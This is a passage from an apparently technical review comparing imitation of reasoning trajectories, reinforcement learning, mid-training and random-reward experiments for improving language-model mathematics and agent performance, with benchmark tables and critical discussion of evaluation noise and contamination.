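The model trained by imitation did better in every comparison, with the largest gap on the hardest mathematics. The result comes from one run with one algorithm, so it doesn't show the limit of what reinforcement learning could do at that size. The imitation model also learned from billions of tokens of reasoning written by a model twenty times larger, while the reinforcement learning model had problems and a verifier.

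### A thousand examples

Within weeks, two academic groups reported that a tiny fraction of this data was enough. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a solution to each. They picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the model was probably not learning the answers.

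Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed. After fine-tuning on these, the same Qwen model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. The researchers compared the AIME score with 6.5% for earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data. The fairer comparison is with the starting model, which Muennighoff's team measured at 26.7%, so the gain is about 30 points.

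Both groups concluded that pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and that the examples "activated" or "elicited" an ability it already had. Ye and colleagues add that this works only if the model knows the subject well and has room to write at length. They see reinforcement learning as a compute-intensive search for good trajectories that a careful curator could write or select directly.

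The choice of examples made a large difference. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 36.7% on AIME after training on a random 1,000 examples from the pool, and 26.7% after training on 1,000 chosen only for variety, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference between the full pool and the paper's chosen thousand runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the result doesn't prove that quantity is irrelevant.

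*s1* also became known for budget forcing. When the model tries to finish its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model carries on and sometimes corrects itself. This raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The accompanying plot showed accuracy climbing with thinking time, much like the one OpenAI had published for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of that slope to cutting the model off early, which lowers accuracy at the short end of the plot. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to use longer reasoning during reinforcement learning, and their accuracy rises past its earlier peak when they think for longer. Training on a thousand trajectories taught the student to reason at length, but the similarity between its curve and o1's does not show that the same ability produced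 both.

Later fine-tuning has produced higher scores than those from early 2025. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on the *s1* questions, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) used about 500,000 problems to compare two teachers, a later version of R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

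| SFT on a 32B Qwen2.5 model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | several sources | 57.1% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 64.4% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 and its checkpoints | 72.6% |
| Li and colleagues | about 500,000 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 78.5% |
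| Li and colleagues | about 500,000 | gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% |

The student in the last row scores higher than the original DeepSeek-R1 (79.8%), although it is a twentieth of the size and was trained without any reinforcement learning. Small differences between rows mean little, because the evaluation methods vary and some students start from the base model while others start from the instruction-tuned one. Still, the first thousand examples account for a good part of the gain, and the next half a million increase it further.

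### Larger datasets and software agents

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, built a public dataset that grew to 1.2 million examples. Hwang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on a sample of 100,000 of these examples. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 50.0% on AIME 2024, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached 36.7%.

Some of the same researchers then moved from mathematics to agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 controlled experiments on how to choose training data, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories. The model's average score on seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs in open-source software, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench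 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks. These were the best results from training Qwen3 or earlier models on open data. Other groups have since started from Qwen3.5.

Two models that other groups trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 tasks each, averaged 26.9% and 26.7%. On SWE-bench alone they did better, at 39.4% and 42.2%. Nobody matched the data or the computing across these models, and Alibaba had already used reinforcement learning in making Qwen3-32B, so the comparison says little about how the methods would fare on equal terms. An experiment on the 8-billion model is cleaner. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen3-8B moved the average of three benchmarks from 2.7% to 3.6%, while SFT on 10,000 trajectories took it to 15.9%. A model that almost never completes a task gives the verifier nothing to reward. (After a round of SFT, reinforcement learning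 helped a good deal.)

For agents, sampling more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. Rewriting 997 questions about the Tezos blockchain into more than 21,000 variants, without adding any new underlying problems, raised scores over the same range by 7.7 points on SWE-bench and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The choice of tasks mattered more than any other decision. Across 95 task sources, models trained on 10,000 examples scored from 0% to 32% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench.

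### How well the gains survive re-testing

Many of the scores from early 2025 came from single runs on very small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests under uniform conditions. Changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, and one more correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points. They therefore averaged ten runs on each AIME set and tuned the sampling settings for each model.

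| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | starting point | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | RL | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | starting point | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | 19.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | starting point | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| s1.1 | SFT, 1,000 examples | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| OpenThinker | SFT, larger dataset | 30.5% | 26.0% |
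| OpenThinker2 | SFT, larger dataset | 53.0% | 41.0% |

Most attempts to improve the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning made no reliable difference. The gains of 10 to 15% reported for the Open-RS models disappeared on re-testing. DeepScaleR was the exception, with improvements that held on the newer AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning on base models produced significant gains, though they were usually smaller than those from Alibaba's instruction tuning. Several of these gains shrank on AIME 2025, which suggests that the developers had tuned their methods to the older test. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning trajectories beat the instruction-tuned starting point in nearly every case, and the gains carried over to the new problems.

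Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT is the more mature method. That is fair for the models they tested, but the table doesn't cleanly compare the two methods. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already been trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples before reinforcement learning, so the easy gains had already been made. The SFT models started lower and learned from a much stronger model. Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained without a teacher model, gained 16 points on each AIME and matched the thousand-example model on the 2024 test. SFT can also overfit. OpenThinker2 did far better than OpenThinker on AIME, but it fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500 and scored lower on two other tests that its developers had not reported.

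The 7-billion-parameter results also qualify the claim that a thousand examples suffice. With that many examples, the 7-billion model got about a sixth of the way from its starting score to OpenThinker2's, while the 32-billion model covered most of the distance to its best result. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that examples only activate an ability the model already has, since the larger model would have more to activate.

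Results with several attempts per problem fit less well with the idea that imitation activates abilities the model already has. If training just made existing solutions more likely, it should help most on the first attempt and less as attempts accumulate. DeepScaleR shows this pattern on AIME 2024, where it gained 9.0 points over its starting model at one attempt but only 0.2 at ten. The model trained on a thousand examples gained 5.7 points at one attempt, 10.9 at five and 13.5 at ten, so imitation apparently added solutions that had been hard to sample before. However, ten attempts is a small number, and the starting model might have caught up at a thousand.

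### What a student takes from a trajectory

A correct trajectory from a strong model isn't necessarily good training data. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b the same problems, kept only solutions with the right final answer, and fine-tuned four models on each teacher's solutions. All four models averaged higher across five mathematics benchmarks when trained on gpt-oss solutions, by about 5 points for the three Qwen models and 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B (50.5% against 29.5%). Longer training and longer answers at test time did not close the gap.

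The training loss was misleading. It fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 nats per token on R1's text but levelled off around 0.6 on gpt-oss's. The lower loss meant that R1's text was easier to predict, so the model had less left to learn from each token. Around three quarters of R1's tokens ended with a loss below 0.1. The tokens that stayed hard to predict were mostly words where the reasoning changes direction, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" for R1 or "Thus" and "Check" for gpt-oss.

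The two teachers also reason differently. R1 often jumps to a new idea before working out the last one, whereas gpt-oss tends to follow a line of deduction to its end. The students picked up these habits, and those trained on R1's work often got lost in side branches. To test this explanation, Li's group deleted random steps from the trajectories before training. The students of gpt-oss got much worse, but the students of R1 barely declined and improved on some tests. When the group instead removed the R1 trajectories that branched most often, the average score rose by as much as 3.6 points, although the student had fewer examples to learn from.

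Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of each trajectory, about 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. This worked better than training on complete trajectories in all three of their main comparisons.

| Student and data | Complete | Beginning and end | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,000 examples | 73.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 examples | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
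| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 examples | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% |

The figures are averages over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. When a model writes its final answer, its attention is highest on the start and end of its reasoning, and the answer became slightly easier to predict when an untrained model rewrote the middle section. Hwang's group suggests that student models fill such gaps using what they learned in earlier training. A gain of one or two points is small compared with the noise on AIME, so it is safer to conclude that the missing fifth did not lower the scores.

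This finding does not apply to every trajectory. The thousand examples in the first row came from R1, whose text is full of repeated checks and abandoned ideas, but deleting steps from gpt-oss's more concise reasoning substantially hurt performance. For agents, Raoof and colleagues got their best results by discarding trajectories of fewer than five turns, and the advantage remained when they held the total number of tokens equal. They too found that a more capable model is not always a better teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of five candidate teachers at the tasks, but its students performed worst, averaging 11.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 18.2% for students of the weaker GLM-4.7.

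### How much of the credit belongs to the teacher

If a student model picks up its teacher's habits, it may also pick up what the teacher learned through reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek drew its 600,000 reasoning examples from a checkpoint that had just been through RL, and OpenAI also trained gpt-oss with RL. Both sides of the 32-billion-parameter comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* therefore depend on RL. One model was trained with RL directly, and the other was trained on the outputs of a 671-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with RL. The second model did better, and for anyone who already had the large model, training it took far less compute.

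Human-written trajectories offer a partial test of imitation without RL, because no RL went into producing them. DeepSeek reports that its distilled models consistently beat models trained on human-written data. Its explanation is that people's written solutions leave out the reflection and checking that led to them, which a student model needs. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues report a score of 6.5% for models fine-tuned on earlier, conventional datasets, which is lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored with no further training. The success of SFT in 2025 therefore came from the new trajectories rather than the format of SFT.

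Some of R1-Zero's ability may come from imitating earlier models, even though it is the standard example of reasoning without demonstrations. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pretraining data of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but found that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says the data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, which allowed the base model to produce plausible candidates for RL to select from.

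To test whether reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without training data from o1-style models, DeepSeek ran it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so evidently it can. But the AIME 2024 score was well below the 55.5% that a 7-billion-parameter model reached after supervised training on DeepSeek's trajectories. The test also can't rule out a contribution from ordinary worked solutions, which are plentiful in any mathematics model's pretraining data.

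SFT lets an individual student model reach new solutions, but the trajectories it learns from must first be discovered, and in the publicly documented cases reinforcement learning played a large part in that. This is consistent with the activation view, because a behaviour that can be taught with a thousand examples must be simple to specify, even if it was hard to discover.

### Copying without the search

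*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article from Thinking Machines, describes a method that separates discovery from learning more clearly. In ordinary distillation the student trains on the teacher's text, so it practises only in situations the teacher gets into. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it is in a situation it hasn't practised, and it makes further mistakes. Long trajectories make this worse. A student that strays on average once in a thousand tokens has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 5,355 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's data, without straying.

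On-policy distillation has the student write the attempt and the teacher grade every token. The quantity to minimise is the reverse KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.001, that token adds a penalty of 6.2. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the term is slightly negative and the student has nothing to fix. "Reverse" refers to whose text the average runs over. SFT averages over the teacher's text and so pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. The reverse form pushes it to stop writing what the teacher would not.

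Lu compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner never reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. It needs no verifier, and a failed attempt is as useful as a successful one, so training doesn't depend on a rare first success.

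Lu finds dense supervision far more compute-efficient than reinforcement learning (RL), and attributes RL's heavy use of compute to search. In Lu's account, RL explores strategies, such as when to check a result or give up on an approach, and uses most of its rollouts to find out which ones work. Once a model has a good strategy, another can learn it with a fraction of the compute. The compute counted for imitation therefore excludes what the developers used to train the teacher. DeepSeek's own comparison clearly favoured distillation, but DeepSeek still thought that advancing beyond human intelligence may require more powerful base models and larger-scale RL.

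## What in the starting model decides how much reinforcement learning can add?

In 2025, several research groups tried to repeat DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training on smaller open models, and the results depended heavily on the starting model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues noted in a progress report that most of the successful attempts used Alibaba's Qwen models, and that the approach seemed hard to reproduce with Meta's Llama models.

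*OctoThinker* compared two starting models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by running GRPO on both with identical settings, using a small set of mathematics problems and 16 rollouts per problem. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose substantially on both easy and hard tests. Llama typically gave a final answer straight away and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its scores rose only slightly, and they fell on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

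The two models are about the same size, so the difference presumably came from what each had learned before reinforcement learning. Neither company has published its pretraining data in enough detail to check. Researchers therefore changed the Llama model, ran reinforcement learning again, and looked at which changes helped.

### Checking, backtracking and other habits

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's accuracy began rising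 rapidly around step 30, when its responses suddenly became much longer.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' outputs: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked, so size alone did not produce the habits. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what appears in successful rollouts, which would explain why a model that never backtracks doesn't learn to.

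To test this, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

| Llama's first round of training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| none | about 30% |
| empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as real reasoning | about 30–35% |
| solutions that show all four habits | as good as Qwen or better |
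| solutions that show the habits but reach wrong answers | same as with correct solutions |

The result with placeholder text rules out the idea that Llama only needed to learn to write longer answers. The result with wrong solutions is more informative, because Llama could not have learned from them how to solve the puzzles. It evidently learned how to search, and then learned from the verifier's feedback which searches succeed. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on all four habits began to backtrack and check its work more often, and to set subgoals and reason backward less often.

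All the examples in that experiment were Countdown puzzles, so Llama might have learned something specific to the game. The researchers therefore prepared two sets of general mathematics from the web, each with 8.3 million tokens, one from documents that displayed the habits and a control set from documents that hardly did. Continued pretraining on the first set let Llama match Qwen after reinforcement learning, while the control set helped little. A Qwen model had rewritten both sets into questions, thoughts and answers, so exposure to Qwen's prose can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the habits caused the improvement, though only for one puzzle and one small Llama model. Gandhi and colleagues expect programming or creative writing to depend on other habits.

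### What OctoThinker added to Llama

Countdown requires very little mathematical knowledge. *OctoThinker* studied what Llama would need for mathematics in general. It mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B in separate runs on different data mixtures, each with a budget of 20 billion tokens, and followed each run with the same reinforcement learning.

| Mid-training data | Effect after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
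| MegaMath-Web-Pro, a high-quality collection of mathematical web pages | large gains |
| FineMath-4plus, another such collection | marginal gains, with the same runaway repetition as before |
| web pages plus 10% short worked solutions | no better than web pages alone |
| the same plus 1% instruction-following data | better than without the instructions after 200 steps |
| web pages plus 10% long reasoning traces | large gains, then sudden drops in accuracy |

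Training on the long traces made Llama reason at length but also caused its responses to grow rapidly during reinforcement learning. A more explicit prompt slowed the growth. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, kept training stable for 400 steps.

Checkpoints taken after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had about the same benchmark scores, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after reinforcement learning. A starting model's benchmark score is therefore an unreliable guide to how much reinforcement learning will add.

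In the final recipe, the team trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, at a constant learning rate. It then split the model into three branches and trained each on about 20 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate. Worked solutions made up 30% of the data in every branch, because gains levelled off beyond that share.

| 3B model before reinforcement learning | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
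|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% |
| after the first 200 billion tokens | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| branch with long reasoning traces | 56.1% | 25.8% |
| branch with short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% |
| branch with both | 64.4% | 30.8% |

The branch with long traces scored lowest of the three before reinforcement learning, but afterward it matched Qwen2.5-3B, while the other two finished slightly behind, especially on hard problems. At 1 billion weights, the long-trace branch did slightly worse than the others, so a very small model may be unable to make use of such data.

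Llama's design therefore doesn't prevent it from learning by reinforcement. But closing the gap took training on about 220 billion tokens, and the most successful branch was trained on traces distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so its results also depend partly on a teacher's reinforcement learning. The team lists doing without such traces as future work.

### IBM's comparison across seven models

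In the largest study of this kind, IBM's *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) mid-trained seven base models with 3 to 24 billion weights from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families. Each model was trained on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science, general web text and conversations, including many reasoning traces. Mid-training alone raised the average mathematics score by 15 to 40 points and the average programming score by 5 to 12. Mistral-7B went from 1.7% to 70.7% on MATH-500.

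The paper reports every stage of the full pipeline for three models. The average in the last column gives equal weight to mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 0.1% | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| | after mid-training | 16.5% | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| | after RL | 20.4% | 36.0% | 29.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | base | 0.5% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
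| | after mid-training | 37.2% | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| | after RL | 40.6% | 52.9% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | base | 0.0% | 26.9% | 9.2% |
| | after mid-training | 28.9% | 24.1% | 25.1% |
| | after RL | 32.9% | 41.8% | 35.1% |

Mid-training added 14 to 18 points to the average, and reinforcement learning added another 9 to 12. Runwal and colleagues conclude that mid-training dominates and reinforcement learning amplifies. This fits the results in competition mathematics, where reinforcement learning added only about 4 points, but not those in science, where it contributed much more than mid-training for all three models. Guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, would score 25%, and several of the earlier scores are below that, so some of the later gain probably comes from learning to state an answer that the grader accepts.

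The science results also show that some of the gain from mid-training appears only after reinforcement learning. Granite scored 52.9% on GPQA after reinforcement learning when its mid-training included science, and 35.5% when it didn't. Neither run used science problems in reinforcement learning. For Llama, adding science to mid-training changed the GPQA score by less than two points before reinforcement learning, but by 11 points after the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Changing the subjects used in reinforcement learning usually changed the overall average by less than two points.

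Without mid-training, Granite finished reinforcement learning about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in programming and 5 in science than it did with mid-training. Reinforcement learning alone also left AIME scores near zero for Granite, Llama and Mistral, though Nemotron-H made moderate progress. As a base model, Nemotron-H already solved 66.6% of a sample of MATH-500 problems, compared with 16.9% for Granite and 2.6% for Llama, so its pretraining had probably covered more mathematics.

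The choice of problems put the base models at a disadvantage. For mathematics, Runwal and colleagues kept problems that the mid-trained Granite solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would fail nearly all of these and so learn almost nothing from them. They used one problem set throughout to make the models comparable, but they say that choosing problems for each model would probably work better. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a base model would get if it began with easier problems. It also doesn't equalise the computing used in the two stages, which Zhang, Neubig and Yue did with synthetic tasks.

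*How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, IBM Research's own account of the work, overstates the advantage over models trained by reinforcement learning alone. It gives that advantage as 29 to 42 points, but in the paper those figures are the final averages.

Runwal and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the weights. Mid-training changed more than 90% of them by over 1%, while reinforcement learning changed about 5% by that much. For Granite, the total movement was about 580 times larger in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the weights by nearly the same amount, and in the same parts of the network, whether or not mid-training had come first, but the resulting gains were very different. The researchers say they have not established why.

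Mid-training raised the median length of Granite's answers to MATH-500 problems from 120 tokens to 2,254. Reinforcement learning then reduced it to 1,700 while improving accuracy further. Nemotron-H's answers also grew longer, but its accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.6% after mid-training before reinforcement learning raised it to 83.0%. The researchers suspect that the new long reasoning interfered with the short, direct solutions the base model was already good at, until training on correctness resolved the conflict.

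### When to mid-train

Runwal and colleagues applied the same mid-training to a 3-billion-weight Granite model at three points in its development. It worked best after long-context training, which extends the length of text a model can handle.

| Checkpoint that received mid-training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier in pretraining | 9.4% | 65.9% | 19.5% |
| end of ordinary pretraining | 10.0% | 61.7% | 17.9% |
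| after long-context training | 23.6% | 77.4% | 25.9% |

A model that can keep track of long texts may learn more from long solutions. A separate experiment supports this: lengthening the mid-training texts from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 raised the same model's AIME score from 27.2% to 31.8%. The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the later checkpoint may just be a better model. Even without mid-training, it scored 16.1% on AIME 2024, more than either earlier checkpoint scored with mid-training. Runwal and colleagues call the finding preliminary and recommend the later checkpoint mainly as a sensible default, since most public base models have already had long-context training.

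In this order, mid-training on short texts cut Granite-3.3's score for finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens from 59.1% to 6.5%. Averaging in a small share of the base model's weights and then briefly training on long texts again raised the score to 42.2%. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes the opposite order, with mid-training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens before the long-context stage. The finished model did better on texts of 64,000 tokens or more than one without mid-training. This comparison measures retrieval, not reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the IBM result, but the best order is unsettled.

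The same developers found that training the model to predict the tool outputs in agent trajectories, such as file contents and error logs, lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by about 10 points. They therefore trained it only on the agent's own words and actions.

### Which behaviour reinforcement learning selects

These interventions changed what Llama and other models had learned, but the original pretraining data remained undisclosed. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, entirely on public data. They combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two recognisably different styles of program code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell from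 an answer's format which dataset the model was drawing on.

During reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, the models' outputs quickly converged on one format, and the others almost disappeared. The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched to TinyGSM's style within its first pass over the problems, which is also when its accuracy rose fastest.

Reinforcement learning usually settled on the format in which the model was most accurate to begin with, which wasn't always the most common one. One model started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and moved almost entirely to TinyGSM during reinforcement learning. But rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that training finds the model's best available method. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions were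 similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet reinforcement learning settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and the model ended up worse.

Model size also affected the choice of format. Given the same three datasets, the 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, even though at the start this was its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM code. It ended up more accurate than the small model. The researchers suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in words, while the small one relied on simpler, more predictable code.

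Choosing a format explains much of the gain but not all of it. Models pretrained with only one set of worked solutions also improved, and the more often TinyGSM appeared in pretraining, the more reinforcement learning added. Some of the improvement carried over to harder problems. Reinforcement learning for the 1-billion-parameter models used only GSM8K problems, but models with OpenMathInstruct2 in their pretraining data gained about 10 points on MATH-500, for example from 33.4% to 43.6%. A model with TinyGSM alone went from 4.8% to 9.6%. On recent AIME problems, single-attempt accuracy barely moved. These models are very small by current standards, but they are among the few for which anyone can trace a behaviour after reinforcement learning back to a known part of the training data.

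### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model already does, some of its benefit might remain even when the reward is useless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training the model using GRPO with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Some rewards that were negatively correlated with the right answer also helped. These spurious rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

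Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to behavior the model already had. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math wrote 65% of its solutions as Python-like code, without running it, and for this model such solutions were correct more often than others. Training with random rewards raised the share of code solutions to over 90%.

Random rewards should push every habit up as often as down, so this explanation needs something that favours some habits over others. The proposed cause is clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to be clipped, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Over many updates, the model drifts towards what it was already likely to write.

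*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that test problems had been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. If Qwen had memorised many of the problems, almost any reward might help it recall the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's own report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and test sets of the MATH benchmark are so similar.

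Both explanations could be true, since a model can have useful habits and memorised answers. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. This favours contamination, but the AIME problems are also harder, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might not be enough there. Neither memorised mathematics nor code easily explains why, in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped Llama on two reasoning tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, for which it almost never wrote code.

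*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, adds a third proposal, that the effect depends on how strong the model is at the task and that the clipping bias is too small to act as a signal. According to the review, the question is still open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Part of the gain may also be a measurement artefact. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a critique of papers whose improvements may be due to starting scores that were measured too low. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

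*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to examine starting models. In one experiment, two checkpoints of OLMo 2 received identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and the later checkpoint changed more. Another experiment used random tokens in place of the training problems. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem accompanied the tokens, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The training text contained no problem to remember and the rewards no information about correctness, so the instruction must have prompted behaviour that was already in the model.

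A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is, by itself, weak evidence of what correct rewards contribute. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a random-reward run as a control.

### How close the good solutions are

Random rewards could also help for a simpler reason, if a large share of all small changes to a model's weights happen to be improvements. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how large that share is. They define the solution density as

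$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for its score on a task, and $\epsilon$ for random noise added to every weight. The density is the chance that the noise raises the score by at least $m$. The size of the noise, $\sigma$, was 0.001. If one change in a thousand is good enough, 5,000 random guesses will include at least one with a probability of 99.3%.

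The density of helpful changes increased steadily with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Most of these changes produced specialists. Among 500 random changes tested on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, those that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood with many helpful changes a thicket, as opposed to a haystack with a few needles.

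Their method for exploiting it, RandOpt, needs no gradients:

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add different random noise to each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of training problems.
3. Keep the best $K$ copies.
4. Have these copies answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

With $K = 50$ and the same training compute as the other methods, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies (a method that repeatedly tries random changes and moves towards the better ones) in most tests on models of up to 8 billion weights. On a cluster of 200 chips, 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes and brought Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to 70% on Countdown.

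The headline comparison favours RandOpt, because RandOpt votes over 50 answers while the PPO and GRPO models answer once. When the other methods also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown. A single RandOpt copy did much worse than the 50 together. But the gain doesn't depend entirely on voting. Gan and Isola fine-tuned one Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model on responses from the best 50 copies, and its GSM8K score rose from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the full ensemble.

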